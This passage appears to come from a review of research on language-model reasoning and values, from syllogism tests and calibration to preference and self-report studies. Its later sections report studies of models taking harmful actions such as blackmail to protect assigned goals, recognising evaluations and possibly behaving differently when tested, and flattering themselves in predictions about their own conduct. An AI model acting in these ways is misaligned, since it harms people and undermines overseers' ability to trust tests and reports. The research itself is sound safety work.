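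Few experiments change the pretraining data to test this directly. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) did so in an artificial world where each task had two variants, one of which stood for misaligned behaviour. Four models saw different amounts of the misaligned variant in pretraining. They were then trained to use the other variant on every task, and finally given a little training to return to the misaligned variant on one task. When that task was hard, the misaligned variant spread further to other tasks in models that had seen more of it in pretraining. The ratio of this spread to the effect on the retrained task rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. When the task was easy, pretraining made little difference.

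Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, studied how good traits spread. They took 66 values from Claude's constitution, trained copies of four base models on one value at a time, and tested each copy on the others. If *a* is how often a model acted on another value before training and *a′* how often it did so afterwards, their score is

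G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ ≥ a, and (a′ − a) / a otherwise

A rise from 60% to 80% closes half the remaining gap and scores 0.5, while a fall from 60% to 30% scores −0.5.

The researchers then tried to predict these scores without training the models on the values. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted the scores, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the network's activity when it applied each value predicted them better, with a correlation of 0.45. The bundles are therefore partly predictable, but they don't follow the connections that the descriptions suggest. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories, so a developer who trains for empathy would also have to test for that effect.

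## Testing finished models for valid inference

Researchers who study a finished commercial model usually can't retrain it, so they vary the problems. They can change an argument's subject while keeping its logic, reword a task, or use questions written after the model's training data ends. Each kind of test rules out only some of the shortcuts a model could use.

### The same logic with different content

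A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises. Here is an invented example: all ferries float, and some things that float are white, so some ferries are white. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, because the white things might all be buoys. Replacing "white" with "ducks" makes this obvious: all ferries float, and some things that float are ducks, so some ferries are ducks. Both arguments have the form "All A are B, some B are C, so some A are C", which is invalid. Someone who accepts the first and rejects the second is judging whether the conclusion is true instead of whether it follows.

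People often accept invalid arguments when they find the conclusion believable. In a well-known 1983 experiment, participants accepted invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) compared people with five language models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of PaLM 2. All five models judged arguments more accurately when logic and belief agreed. People and three of the models tended to accept believable conclusions whatever the logic, but logic affected their judgments more when the conclusion was unbelievable. On an easier task, completing sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", people and models made few mistakes, and content had no detectable effect on accuracy. So these models had some grasp of logic, but belief interfered with it on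 harder problems. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites a 2025 result that extends these content effects to the inference rules of propositional logic, the logic of "if", "and", "or" and "not".

In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 newer models on 160 syllogisms. They wrote 40 syllogisms and made three more versions of each: one with nonsense words, one with the premises swapped, and one with both changes. They defined belief bias as a model's accuracy when logic and belief agree minus its accuracy when they conflict.

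| Model | Agree | Conflict | Reported bias | Bias expected from answering habits alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 99.2% | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% | +31.6 | +23 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% | +28.0 | +30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7% | 75.4% | −13.7 | −25 |

The last column, calculated from the published totals, shows the gap each model would have if the rates at which it accepted valid and invalid arguments didn't depend on the conclusion. It is needed because Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, so 64 of the 82 "agree" problems are invalid and 58 of the 78 "conflict" problems are valid. A model that called every argument invalid would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, an apparent belief bias of 52 points.

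Qwen3-Next Thinking rejected more than half of the valid arguments, and this tendency explains its whole gap. For Llama 3.3, about 9 points of the gap are left over, and belief might explain them. Gemma 3 accepted most arguments, so it probably has a belief bias of about 11 points despite its negative score.

The best models aren't affected by this problem, since they got nearly everything right. Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave the same answer to all four versions of 99% of the syllogisms, which is close to what Højer means by inferential invariance. Consistency alone is weak evidence of valid inference, though, since Llama 3.2 3B was more consistent than the much larger Llama 3.3 mainly because it rejected almost every argument. Learning from human text evidently doesn't make belief bias inevitable. But there are few kinds of syllogism, and a model could have had a lot of practice on them, so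 a perfect score doesn't show that it would follow logic rather than belief in a long argument about politics.

Asking a model to write out its steps doesn't reliably help. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the steps often end in the same biased answer, because the model treats a plausible conclusion as valid even while it appears to be checking the logic.

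Content effects were also the subject of a 2026 contest, SemEval Task 11. As *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) explains, the organisers scored each entry by

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

An entry whose answers don't depend on believability gets a score equal to its accuracy, while a content effect of 1 cuts the score to 59% of accuracy. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system in which a language model only translates the sentences into logical formulas, and a theorem prover decides whether the conclusion follows. A high score for such a system is evidence that the model can translate, since the prover does the inference.

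### Mistakes that people and models share

Some human-like mistakes do not depend on belief. In *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) gave PaLM 2 base models two premises and asked what followed. The premises used unrelated terms, such as "hunters", "analysts" and "swimmers", so that no conclusion would seem more believable than another. Of the 64 possible pairs of premises, 27 have a valid conclusion. On these, people were right about 50% of the time and the best model about 75%.

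One of the pairs is "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists". If there are any bakers, it follows that some chemists are not artists. Only 3% of people's answers were correct. Most people concluded that no artists are chemists, but an artist could be a chemist without being a baker. PaLM 2 models were prone to the same confident mistakes. The larger models were slightly more prone to them, although more accurate overall. The order of the terms also influenced both people's and models' answers, even where it made no logical difference.

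The right answer for the other 37 pairs is "nothing follows", which the models almost never gave. If these pairs count as failures, the best model's accuracy over all 64 pairs falls to about 32%. Eisape and colleagues found that their step-by-step prompt made this problem worse, so the problem may partly reflect the prompt rather than a lack of competence.

A model that copied the participants would have been right about half the time on the 27 pairs. But a higher score doesn't show that the models corrected the human errors in their training data, because people who write books and articles probably reason more carefully than volunteers in an online experiment.

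Lampinen and colleagues also used the Wason selection task, in which people's mistakes differed from the models'. The participant sees four cards, showing D, F, 3 and 7, and must choose which to turn over to check the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The right choice is D and 7, since only a D without a 3 would break the rule. Most people choose D and 3, the two cards the rule mentions. In an earlier study, even mathematicians got fewer than half of these abstract problems right. Both people and models tend to do better when the rule is realistic, such as a minimum age for drinking alcohol.

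The models were generally more accurate than people on this task. They were less likely to pick the two cards the rule mentions, but more likely to pick a card the rule doesn't apply to, such as F. If they had only been copying people's answers, they should have made the same mistakes. This evidence isn't very strong, because the models' pattern of errors depended partly on how the researchers converted probabilities into answers.

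Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible origins for the content effects. The models may have copied bad inferences from human writing, or they may have arrived at the same shortcut as people because it is useful to both. Most of what people write is believable, so favouring believable statements helps a model predict text, just as relying on what they know usually helps people reach true conclusions. Either origin would produce the same errors on the same syllogisms, so to tell them apart researchers would have to change the training data, for example by removing fallacious arguments while leaving ordinary facts in place. If the content effect remained, copying couldn't be the main cause.

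### Working out a rule from examples

Syllogisms test whether a model can apply logic to given premises. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) tests whether models can discover a logical rule for themselves. The model sees small sets of shapes and must decide which are "wudsy". The rule might be "blue or small, but not both", or it might depend on the rest of the set, as in "the only blue object". After each set, the model is shown the right answers. The table gives accuracy on the last quarter of the objects, when the model has already seen plenty of evidence.

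| Learner | Rules about single objects | Rules about the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 74% |
| Gemma 7B | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-2 | 70% | 71% |

GPT-4 and Gemma did at least as well as people on the simpler rules. In the last column, a score in the seventies is poor evidence that a model found the rule, because GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, scored 71% on a shorter version of the task.

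Loo and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to state the rule it was using. Its labels matched its stated rule about 96% of the time, so the two probably had a common source. But the stated rule was equivalent to the true one in only 44% of the simpler cases, and never in the harder ones. For instance, when the true rule was "the only blue object in the set", GPT-4's stated rule was that small blue rectangles and triangles were wudsy, which fitted 82% of the labels. This is a milder version of Kripke's puzzle, because the model's rule differed from the true one but agreed with it on most of the cases the model had seen.

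The paper's title refers mainly to a further experiment, which fine-tuned Gemma on people's answers. The model's probabilities then accounted for 85% of the variation in people's responses to new lists of objects, including their mistakes. A copy fine-tuned on the correct answers accounted for only 58%. Much of the resemblance thus came from training on human responses. The first model's fit to people was close to zero when the rule involved the majority colour, a concept left out of its training.

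Good reasoners also look for evidence against their own ideas. In another of Wason's tasks, the player is told that the triple 2, 4, 6 fits a hidden rule and has to work out the rule. Someone who suspects "numbers that rise by two" might test 10, 12, 14, which also fits the suspected rule. Testing 1, 2, 3 is more useful, because if it fits the hidden rule, the suspected rule is wrong. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) gave language models this game and measured how often they tried triples that conflicted with their current guess. Models that did this more often tended to succeed more. Models that wrote a reasoning trace first also succeeded more often, but they did not test their guesses any more critically, which a test that recorded only success would have missed.

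### Familiar and unfamiliar versions of a task

A model with a general method should do about as well on an unfamiliar version of a problem as on a familiar one. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) applied this idea to altered versions of school mathematics problems, and *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) applied it to common and rare versions of the same task. Lampinen and colleagues mention a related finding that language models reasoned more accurately about numbers that occur frequently. Such results show that familiarity affects performance, but they don't rule out a general method, since people are also less reliable with unfamiliar material.

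In the invented-language experiments of Zimmerman and colleagues, models could follow unfamiliar rules, but ordinary patterns of text still constrained what they wrote. The study's one base model showed weaker effects than the other models.

A model's failure is hard to interpret if the test makes success impossible. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models failed on hard puzzles. Critics replied that limits on answer length explained part of the failure and that some of the puzzles had no solution.

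Some puzzles have solutions too long for a model to write out. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs. A stack of *n* discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 10 discs take 1,023 moves and 15 take 32,767. If each move takes ten tokens to write, the solution for 15 discs is more than 300,000 tokens long, and a model that could write only 64,000 would fail even if it applied the method perfectly. Asking for a short program that prints the moves would test whether the model knows the method, and asking for the next move from a position halfway through would test whether it can apply it. If it failed both, a lack of competence would be a much better explanation than the length limit. If a test includes puzzles that have no solution, a model that says so should be marked correct.

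### Calibration and coherence

Probability provides standards for inference when logic alone can't settle the answer. One is calibration. If a model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence and 80 of them are right, it is calibrated on those questions. If only 65 are right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Calibration is different from knowledge, since a forecaster who gives every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated without knowing how any toss will land.

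*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measures a model's confidence by asking it the same open-ended question many times and grouping the answers by meaning. If seven of ten replies amount to "Canberra" and three to "Sydney", the model's confidence in Canberra is 70%. By this measure, base models are well calibrated, although their training scores only one token at a time and has no explicit target for confidence.

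Training favors calibration because miscalibration makes predictions worse. Suppose a model gives 80% to answers that are right 65% of the time, and 20% to the alternative. Its average loss on them is −0.65 ln 0.8 − 0.35 ln 0.2, or about 0.71. Lowering the 80% to 65% would reduce the loss to about 0.65. Training tends to remove such an error if a simple adjustment can correct it. Calibration is one of the clearest cases of a model acquiring an inferential standard from ordinary text without instruction. But the loss measures how closely the model matches the distribution of its training data, so a low loss doesn't guarantee calibration where that data is wrong. It also doesn't cover other kinds of confidence, such as a percentage the model states in words.

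Post-training changes the incentive, because a reward for correct final answers gives a model no reason to spread its answers in proportion to its uncertainty. For example, a model might give its most frequent answer to each question in a group 70% of the time, and that answer might be right for 70% of the questions. If reinforcement learning makes the model always give that answer, it is still right for 70% of the questions, but its measured confidence is now 100%. The model could lose its calibration in this way without its best guesses getting any worse. Zhang's mathematics experiments found a loss of variety after reinforcement learning, which makes this a realistic concern, though loss of variety isn't a direct measure of calibration.

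Probabilities should also be coherent with one another. Floridi and colleagues describe the axioms that Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933 as formal rules for coherent reasoning under uncertainty. No probability is negative, the probability that some outcome occurs is 1, and the probability that one of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Someone who gives rain tomorrow a 70% chance and no rain a 40% chance breaks these rules. If she bets accordingly, she will pay 70p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 40p for one worth £1 if it doesn't, and lose 10p whether or not it rains.

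A language model's probabilities for the next token always obey the axioms of probability, because the last step of the calculation scales them to add up to 1. But this applies only within one context. If a user asks in one conversation whether it will rain and in another whether it will stay dry, nothing in the network's design makes the two probabilities of "yes" add up to 1. Testing a model for coherence therefore requires comparing its answers to related questions.

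How beliefs change also matters. Someone told that birds fly and that Pip is a bird should expect Pip to fly, then give up that expectation on learning that Pip is a penguin. *DERELAB* (2026) tests whether models revise such conclusions when new evidence conflicts with them. It found significant confirmation bias, a tendency to stick with the earlier belief, in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. One of the two apparent exceptions was an artefact of question order.

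GPT-5.1 showed the bias strongly for general rules with exceptions (a score of 0.94) and much less for properties that things inherit from their class (0.25). The first kind of problem had more complicated updates, including sources of different reliability and chains of exceptions. Qwen3-32B showed less bias when it could write out its reasoning first. A model that is almost perfect on syllogisms may be poor at revising its conclusions, so the two skills need separate tests.

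### A perfect score in the law school exam

The Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which American law schools use to select students, asks multiple-choice questions about arguments and difficult passages. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models a 77-question test from April 2025. With a minimal prompt, Kimi K2 Thinking answered every question correctly. DeepSeek-R1 did the same with two other prompts, and GPT-5 made one mistake, which still earns the top score of 180.

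The perfect scores don't distinguish these models from other strong ones. Kimi answered 97.2% of 1,037 older LSAT questions correctly, and a model with that accuracy has about an 11% chance of getting 77 out of 77. Ku tested six strong models with three prompts each, so a few perfect scores are unsurprising. More importantly, five of the six scored above 97% on the older questions.

Memorisation probably doesn't explain the strong models' results. The developers say that all eight models' training data end before April 2025. The strong models also did about as well on the new test as on the older questions, which they might have seen, although 77 questions are too few to detect a small difference. When the answer choices were rearranged, the six strong models went from right to wrong or from wrong to right on at most 6.2% of the older questions, so they hadn't just learned which letter to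 pick.

But a new question can still resemble the training data. Each LSAT is similar to earlier ones, and official explanations exist for past questions. A model could learn which kinds of flaw the examiners like and how they disguise wrong answers. That skill would be more general than memorized answers, but it might not help much with a badly argued contract. It also wouldn't show that the model keeps to valid reasoning when a user hopes for a different conclusion, because an exam gives the model no incentive to choose a wrong answer.

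Two of the eight models were much smaller and had been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. They wrote traces in the same style but got only 53% and 56% of the new questions right, so the style of careful reasoning is evidently easier to copy than the reasoning itself. On one question, DeepSeek-R1 found the assumption that the argument needed, while one of the small models wrote a plausible discussion but missed the gap in the argument and chose an irrelevant assumption.

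Ku could switch off the reasoning phase in two models. The table shows their accuracy on the older questions.

| Model | Type of question | With reasoning phase | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Logical reasoning | 99.1% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5 | Reading comprehension | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Logical reasoning | 97.9% | 94.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Reading comprehension | 97.8% | 97.5% |

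Without a separate reasoning phase, GPT-5's score on the new test fell from 98.7% to 93.5% and Claude Opus 4's from 98.7% to 90.9%. For Claude, almost all the benefit of the phase was in logical reasoning, which suggests that it does more than give the model extra time with the text. But both models still scored above 90% without the phase, so most of their success didn't depend on it. They may still have reasoned to some extent in the visible answer, since the minimal prompt didn't forbid explanations.

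Ku describes the strong models' remaining errors as deterministic, because a model that misses a question typically gives the same wrong answer all five times. The figures for GPT-5 don't fit this description well. When Ku sampled five answers to each of the older questions, GPT-5's first answer was wrong on 28 of them, and a majority vote among the five corrected 18. GPT-5 usually answered those 18 correctly but missed them on the first attempt, so these were errors of performance in Chomsky's sense. The other ten are more likely to reflect a gap in competence.

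## Testing finished models for stable values

A perfect score on an ethics exam would show that a model knows what people value, but not that it acts for the sake of those values. So researchers have also tested whether models' preferences are consistent, and whether those preferences or the models' statements about themselves predict their behavior.

### Moral judgements without human labels

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, asked how much base models know about morality before anyone trains them as assistants. They used a method called Internal Coherence Maximization, which other researchers introduced in 2025. It gives the model many unlabelled claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and searches for the true-or-false labels that fit together best. In simplified form, it looks for the highest

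score = sum of log p(label | claim, all the other labelled claims) − penalty for contradictions

The sum is high if the model could have predicted each label from the others. The penalty rules out combinations such as "A is more pleasant than B" and "B is more pleasant than A". The search starts with a few random labels, then labels or relabels one claim at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and, to avoid getting stuck, occasionally keeps one that lowers it.

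Alizadeh and colleagues tried this with four open base models on 2,024 claims from the Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgements by crowdworkers. For every model, at least 81% of the labels matched the human ones. The chat versions of the same models matched fewer when asked directly. Results varied more on a second benchmark, ETHICS. For the small model Mistral 7B, accuracy on everyday morality rose from 67% to 96%, but accuracy on questions about which of two experiences is more pleasant rose only from 49% to 60%.

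The researchers also tested whether models would affirm 38 human rights for 213 groups of people. Base models failed in 12% of cases and chat models in 10%, compared with 4% for the new method. Some of these failures may not be moral mistakes. A model that denies that people in a dictatorship have the right to leave their country may just be describing the facts. All the models did better when the statements used the wording "should have the right".

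Nobody gave the models labels, but their pretraining text contained many human opinions about right and wrong. The ETHICS questions had also been public since 2020, so the training data may have included some of the answers. Consistency alone doesn't favour good values either. Swapping every "true" and "false" would leave the labels just as consistent, in the same way that the reversed explanation of Mira's behaviour fitted as well as the natural one. The search arrives at the usual labels because the model predicts that people would write them.

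This is good evidence that base models know a lot about human morality. But the models only sorted claims and never had to act on them, so the result doesn't show commitment to morality, since someone who understood it without caring about it could have sorted the claims just as well.

### Formal tone or universalism

Someone who knows what people generally value may still misjudge what a particular person cares about. Suppose a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An assistant might conclude either that she wants explanations or that she wants family doctors.

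*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) turns this problem into a confound-then-deconfound test. It puts the training examples in the prompt instead of changing the network. In each example, a user chooses between two AI agents. She might always choose a formal agent that shows universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) over an informal one that shows justice. The model then has to predict whether she would choose an informal agent that shows universalism or a formal one that shows justice.

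The benchmark uses eleven deep values, including fidelity, tradition and benevolence, and twenty surface features that crowdworkers had rated as shallow. Ashkinaze and colleagues combined them in 400 ways across settings such as healthcare and finance. They call their measure the deep value generalisation rate:

rate = predictions that follow the value / all predictions

A model that always followed the value would score 1, one that always followed the surface feature would score 0, and guessing would score 0.5. Nine models averaged 0.30. The table also shows the results when the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning or told the model to follow the deeper value.

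| Model | Ordinary prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Told to follow the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
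| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

Every model followed the surface feature more often than the value. Larger models weren't reliably better, since the smaller model scored higher in three of five comparisons within a family. Reasoning lowered scores, perhaps because the written steps often mentioned the surface features. Of the values tested, models followed tradition about half the time, but they followed fidelity and self-improvement least often.

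Showing a model 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference. The Bayesian account predicts this, since every example fits both explanations equally well. The score therefore measures the model's inductive bias, which favoured the surface feature with these examples.

The models may not have been wrong, because the examples never showed which feature the user cared about, and people do sometimes choose an assistant for its tone. Ashkinaze and colleagues checked with human participants that the values were recognisable and could reasonably guide a choice. In one check, people who were told which value the user preferred predicted her choice correctly 91% of the time. But none of the three checks gave people the models' task, so nobody knows how often a person would pick the value from the examples alone. The low scores after explicit instructions are better evidence of a weakness. Models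 did well when told which values the options stood for, so their main difficulty seems to be working out the value from a pattern of choices. All nine models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

The benchmark tests whether a model can infer a user's values, not whether it has those values as goals. Inferring them correctly would also help a model manipulate the user, and a model that aims to serve her could still get them wrong. But a model that aims to serve people's values has to find out what those values are.

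### Preferences that fit a utility function

If a model has goals of its own, its preferences should at least be consistent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this with 23 models and 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, then looked for a utility function, a set of numbers that would account for the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

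P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average utility is 1 for *x* and 0 for *y*, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

Larger models' choices fitted a utility function better. They also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

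Some of the preferences were ones that no developer would have chosen. To compare lives in different countries, the researchers fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

where *N* is the number of lives. If two countries have the same *a*, then the number of lives in one that are worth a life in the other is e raised to the power of the difference in *b* divided by *a*. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, although the model may deny any such preference if asked outright.

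Larger models also had more similar preferences, even across developers. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping pretraining data explains this. If so, models learn shared preferences from ordinary text without anyone specifying them. But developers also train their assistants towards similar ideals, which could produce some of the agreement.

However, consistency is weak evidence of a goal. A program that always picked the outcome that came first in the alphabet would never produce a cycle, but it would have no goals. To show that a ranking reflects goals, researchers need evidence that the ranking affects what the model does when nobody is asking it to rank things.

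### Offering a model what it prefers

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for such an effect. They first repeated the preference test on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, using outcomes that involved religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices held back for checking, so these models' preferences were consistent too.

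The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures. The prompt described each task as a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. One version of the prompt used an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other used one it had ranked low. Three language models compared the two entries without seeing the outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt to check whether the quality of the entries could change at all.

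| Prompt | Compared with | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome as prize | Low-ranked outcome as prize | 51.2% |
| High-ranked outcome as prize | Funding for a children's hospital as prize | 48.6% |
| Urges the model to do its best | No such urging | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls the model "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome as prize | No prize | 40.5% |

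Offering the models their favourite outcomes as prizes made no reliable difference to their work. They could have done better, because urging them on improved the work for 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. A wider gap in utility between the two prizes didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote essays. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't improve the work compared with no prize.

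A conscientious translator would also do the same work whichever charity benefited, so a model that does this may still care about the outcome. The models did worse work for harmful causes, so they weren't indifferent to every consequence. But Zhou and Ackerman had chosen causes that post-training probably discourages, so the models may have learned to react to that kind of request. Zhou and Ackerman haven't tested the most capable models, and preferences might still affect other kinds of behaviour. They cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused.

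### Honesty against kindness

Stable values should also keep roughly the same weight when the instructions change. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, measured the weights with a model from psychology that explains why people say a terrible cake was "not amazing". The speaker chooses the remark with the highest total utility:

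U = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression

The last term covers how honest and how kind the speaker wants to seem. Murthy and colleagues gave language models scenes in which someone asks for an opinion of a cake, poem or presentation, and inferred the weights from the remarks the models chose.

When told to be informative or to make the listener feel good, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave that goal more weight, as expected, but they shifted more than people did with similar instructions. A willingness to follow instructions, which most users want, would explain this. The balance between honesty and kindness in these models depended heavily on their instructions.

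In a separate experiment, Murthy and colleagues trained open models on people's or other models' preferences between answers. Most of the change in the weights came in the first quarter of training, and the starting model mattered more than the feedback data or the training method. They suggest that pretraining has a lasting influence. However, the starting models had already been through instruction training, which may explain part of the difference.

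### What models say about themselves

Finding out what a model will do would be much easier if one could simply ask it. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how well this works, using nine sets of tests that cover flattery, lying under pressure, breaking company policy and other conduct. One test measures, for each of many exam subjects, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The researchers asked the model to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear match, and 0 would mean that the predictions did not help identify the riskier situations.

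The study tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning. The important comparison is between each model's answers to questions about itself and its answers to the same questions about "capable AI agents in general".

| Information given to the model | Correlation when asked about itself | Correlation when asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
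| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Models were no better at predicting their own behaviour than at describing how an AI would typically behave. The average of what other models said about themselves, after they had seen the questions, predicted a model's behaviour better (0.35) than the model's own answer did. The average of how other models actually behaved predicted it better still (0.53).

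The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was more flattering answers. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly predicted that it would never give in to an objecting user in any subject.

More capable models weren't detectably better at this, although the uncertainty was too large to rule out a small improvement. Training models on records of their own behaviour improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they had behaved before the training. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from text, and that nothing in ordinary training rewards them for noticing how they differ from it. This would also help explain how the clerk in the shipping experiment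 could endorse the Charter while choosing crews by price.

Arguments about alignment sometimes rest on such descriptions. The forum post *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* reports asking 22 models how they would want to be modified. All of them rejected clearly harmful changes. Anthropic's models also strongly preferred better-aligned changes (correlations between 0.62 and 0.72), while xAI's Grok 4.1 showed almost no such preference (0.037). The post concludes, against Garriga-Alonso, that models do not become aligned unless developers aim for it. The differences suggest that developers' training affects how models describe themselves, but given Blandfort and Pawar's results, they are poor evidence of how the models would treat a real chance to change themselves.

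### Goals that can be kept only by doing harm

The blackmail test puts a model in a situation where it can protect a goal only by harming someone. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) studied 252 such conflicts, made by combining 14 goals with 18 harms. They used only one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, from 2024.

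They first asked the model which goals would be worse to lose and which harms were more serious, and turned the answers into two scales. They then stated each conflict in a few lines and measured how strongly the model preferred harm to refusal, expressed as log odds. A simple formula predicted much of the result:

preference for harm = constant + b × importance of goal − c × severity of harm

It explained 56% of the variation on conflicts left out of the fitting, compared with 23% for the goals alone and 30% for the harms alone. The model had never compared a goal with a harm when the researchers made the scales. Its rankings therefore carried over to new choices, unlike the rankings in Zhou and Ackerman's competitions. But the model was still choosing between two stated options, and the task had assigned its goals.

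In the next experiment, the model chose harm or refusal and then had to act by calling a software tool. Sometimes the researchers wrote the choice into the transcript. The model carried out the harm about 98% of the time after a choice of harm and about 3% of the time after a choice of refusal. These rates barely depended on the conflict, so one inserted token could largely determine the action even where the model would normally have chosen otherwise. The model's actions almost always matched its words because it followed the transcript, whoever had written it. A stable aversion to harm should have made the model hold back more often.

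How the researchers presented a conflict also mattered. They placed 94 of the conflicts in fictional scenarios and varied how the model had to respond and how much it had to find out.

| Presentation | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Scenario, answer by choosing one of two labels | 37.5% |
| Scenario, answer in free text | 47.8% |
| Scenario, answer by tool call | 73.8% |
| Mailbox, with the facts and the harmful option stated | 45.3% |
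| Mailbox, with the facts shown but not the option | 25.4% |
| Mailbox, where the model must find the facts | 2.8% |

The last row looks reassuring, and a safety report might give only that figure. Jaipersaud and Creager split it into two factors:

harmful rate = share of runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful

The model neither did the harm nor refused in 84% of the runs, which accounts for most of the low rate of harm. In the other 16%, a little under a fifth of its decisions were harmful. A more capable model that found the facts more reliably could do much more harm without having worse values. A language model classified the runs, and it agreed with one of the researchers on 25 of the 30 runs checked.

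### When the model recognises the test

All these tests rely on a model behaving the same way in a test as in use. A model that can tell the difference might not. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that internal activity differed between test prompts and ordinary ones in all six models examined. It also describes how an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

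Passing tests is much weaker evidence of honesty if a dishonest model can often recognise them. Suppose one model is always honest, and another is honest when it recognises a test but otherwise lies half the time. If the second model never recognises tests, it has less than one chance in a million of passing 20 in a row, so 20 passes are very strong evidence of honesty. If it recognises 90% of tests, it has a 95% chance of passing each one and a 36% chance of passing all 20. In that case, 20 passes raise the odds that a model is the honest one by less than a factor of three. Adding more tests that the second model recognises doesn't help, because both models would pass them.

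*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) covers 37 open models and finds at least three loosely related traits behind the usual measures of evaluation awareness, so a model that can identify a test may not act differently in it. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) similarly argues that models think about tests in different ways, with different effects on their behaviour, and that a single rate of awareness hides these differences.

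A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens some of the evidence more than the rest. A model can hide moral knowledge, but it can't easily fake knowledge it doesn't have, so the results from base models are fairly safe. Good conduct is much easier to fake. Blandfort and Pawar report that some leading models almost never misbehaved in their agentic tests, but they can't tell whether this was because the models recognised the tests. Bad results also become harder to interpret, since a model might do something in an obvious fiction that it wouldn't do to a real person. A model that thinks the sponsor of a writing competition is imaginary has no reason to work harder for the prize, however much it cares about the outcome.

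### What each test could refute

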